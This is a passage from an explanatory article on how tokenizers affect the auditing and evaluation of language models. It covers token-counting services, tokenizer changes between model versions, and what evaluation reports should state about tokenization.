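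Published tokenizers make these checks possible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card gives the tokenizer's name and size (201,088 tokens) and states that its code is public. This tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o, so Finke could use the weights of an open model to find tokens that cause trouble in a closed one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a commercial reason to publish tokenizers, which is that companies charge by the token and customers can verify a bill only if they can count tokens themselves. But Finke's results also give companies a reason to keep tokenizers secret, because the vocabulary and weights together reveal something about the training data.

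Anthropic offers a counting service instead of a public tokenizer. According to Anthropic's current *Token counting* documentation, the service returns the total number of tokens in a message, an estimate that may include tokens added by Anthropic's system. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which measured how tokenizers treat African languages, excluded Claude and Gemini from its main comparison because only token counts were available for them. Without token boundaries, an outsider can't tell which words the tokenizer splits, whether a prompt ends inside a token or which strings to check for poor training.

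Auditors can infer a little about a tokenizer from token counts. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that as a number grew longer, the count from Claude's counting service rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on up to the fortieth. The paper concludes that the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the start of the number, but grouping from the end would give the same counts. It acknowledges that it can't exclude a split that changes as the number grows, which is what grouping from the end would produce. Singh and Strouse's experiments with addition showed that the direction of grouping can matter a great deal.

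Matching token counts can also suggest that two models share a tokenizer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, notes that OpenAI had not confirmed whether GPT-6 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-5. An outside developer found that seven models from the two generations gave identical counts on each of 31 test texts. This is good evidence, though not proof. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes three cases in which unrelated tokenizers appeared to match on short prompts but differed on longer text. It also notes that an intermediary may alter the reported counts, so comparing differences between models is safer than using the raw numbers.

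A tokenizer can change between versions of a product. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, says that the model's new tokenizer turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. Willison measured a factor of 1.46 on Anthropic's system prompt for the model, but only 1.08 on a 30-page document. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 still use this tokenizer, and that it typically produces about 30% more tokens than models before Opus 4.7 did. Willison reports a similar increase from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

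A change of tokenizer can distort a comparison between model versions even if the new model is better. If an evaluation limits answers to 10,000 tokens and the new tokenizer needs 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, the limit allows only as much text as about 7,400 tokens did before. A model that would have finished its answer under the old tokenizer may run out of room. Results from tests of unusual spellings, letter counting or arithmetic may also change because the new tokenizer splits the test items differently. An outsider who sees only the total token count for each prompt can detect that the tokenizer has changed but can't separate its effects from those of new training.

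### Scoring, input or ability?

A low score can come from how the evaluator scored the answer, the input the model received, or what the model can do, and each cause needs a different test.

| Source of failure | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The evaluator scores `D` after a separate space when the model learned `_D` | Score the same questions with the canonical token, or let the model write its answer and compare the text |
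| Input | The prompt ends inside a token, or a name is an under-trained token | Keep the text the same and change the split, or use the exact conversion |
| Ability | The model adds numbers incorrectly | Check whether the errors remain after the other two tests |

Splitting the text into different tokens doesn't fix every input failure. Altıntaş and colleagues note that some tokenizers turn tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces into a single space. Python marks program structure with indentation, so a model with such a tokenizer never receives part of the code. The evaluator would have to express the indentation in some other way to find out whether the model can understand the program.

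Tests of ability are less conclusive. Llama 3.1 8B counted letters more accurately when Zheng and colleagues gave it the text as single characters, so at least some of its original errors came from the tokenization. The remaining errors may come from poor counting or from the unfamiliar split, which usually lowers performance. Training the model on the new split would help separate these explanations, although a model that improves with training has also learned something about the task.

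### What an evaluation report should state

An evaluation report should identify the tokenizer, its version, and any step that alters the text before tokenization, such as merging spaces. It should list the exact tokens at the end of the prompt and the exact tokens that count as answers, because a printed prompt doesn't show whether the final space was a separate token. If the evaluator can't obtain the tokens, the report should say so and give the test date and the token counts for a fixed set of long texts, so that anyone who repeats the test can check whether the tokenizer has changed.

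A report should give losses in bits per byte, along with the vocabulary size and the average number of bytes per token, so that readers can calculate an untrained model's score. For multiple-choice tests, it should also give the total probability the model gives to the offered options, because a difference in loss that comes only from this total doesn't show which option the model gives the highest probability.

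Limits on answer length should be comparable across tokenizers. An evaluator can set them in characters or bytes, or report how many answers reached the limit. For tests of names, rare words or numbers, the evaluator should report results separately for items the tokenizer keeps whole and items it splits. Moving a single space changed which model came first on MMLU, so when the main conclusion is a ranking, the evaluator should repeat the test with another reasonable scoring convention and report whether the order changes.
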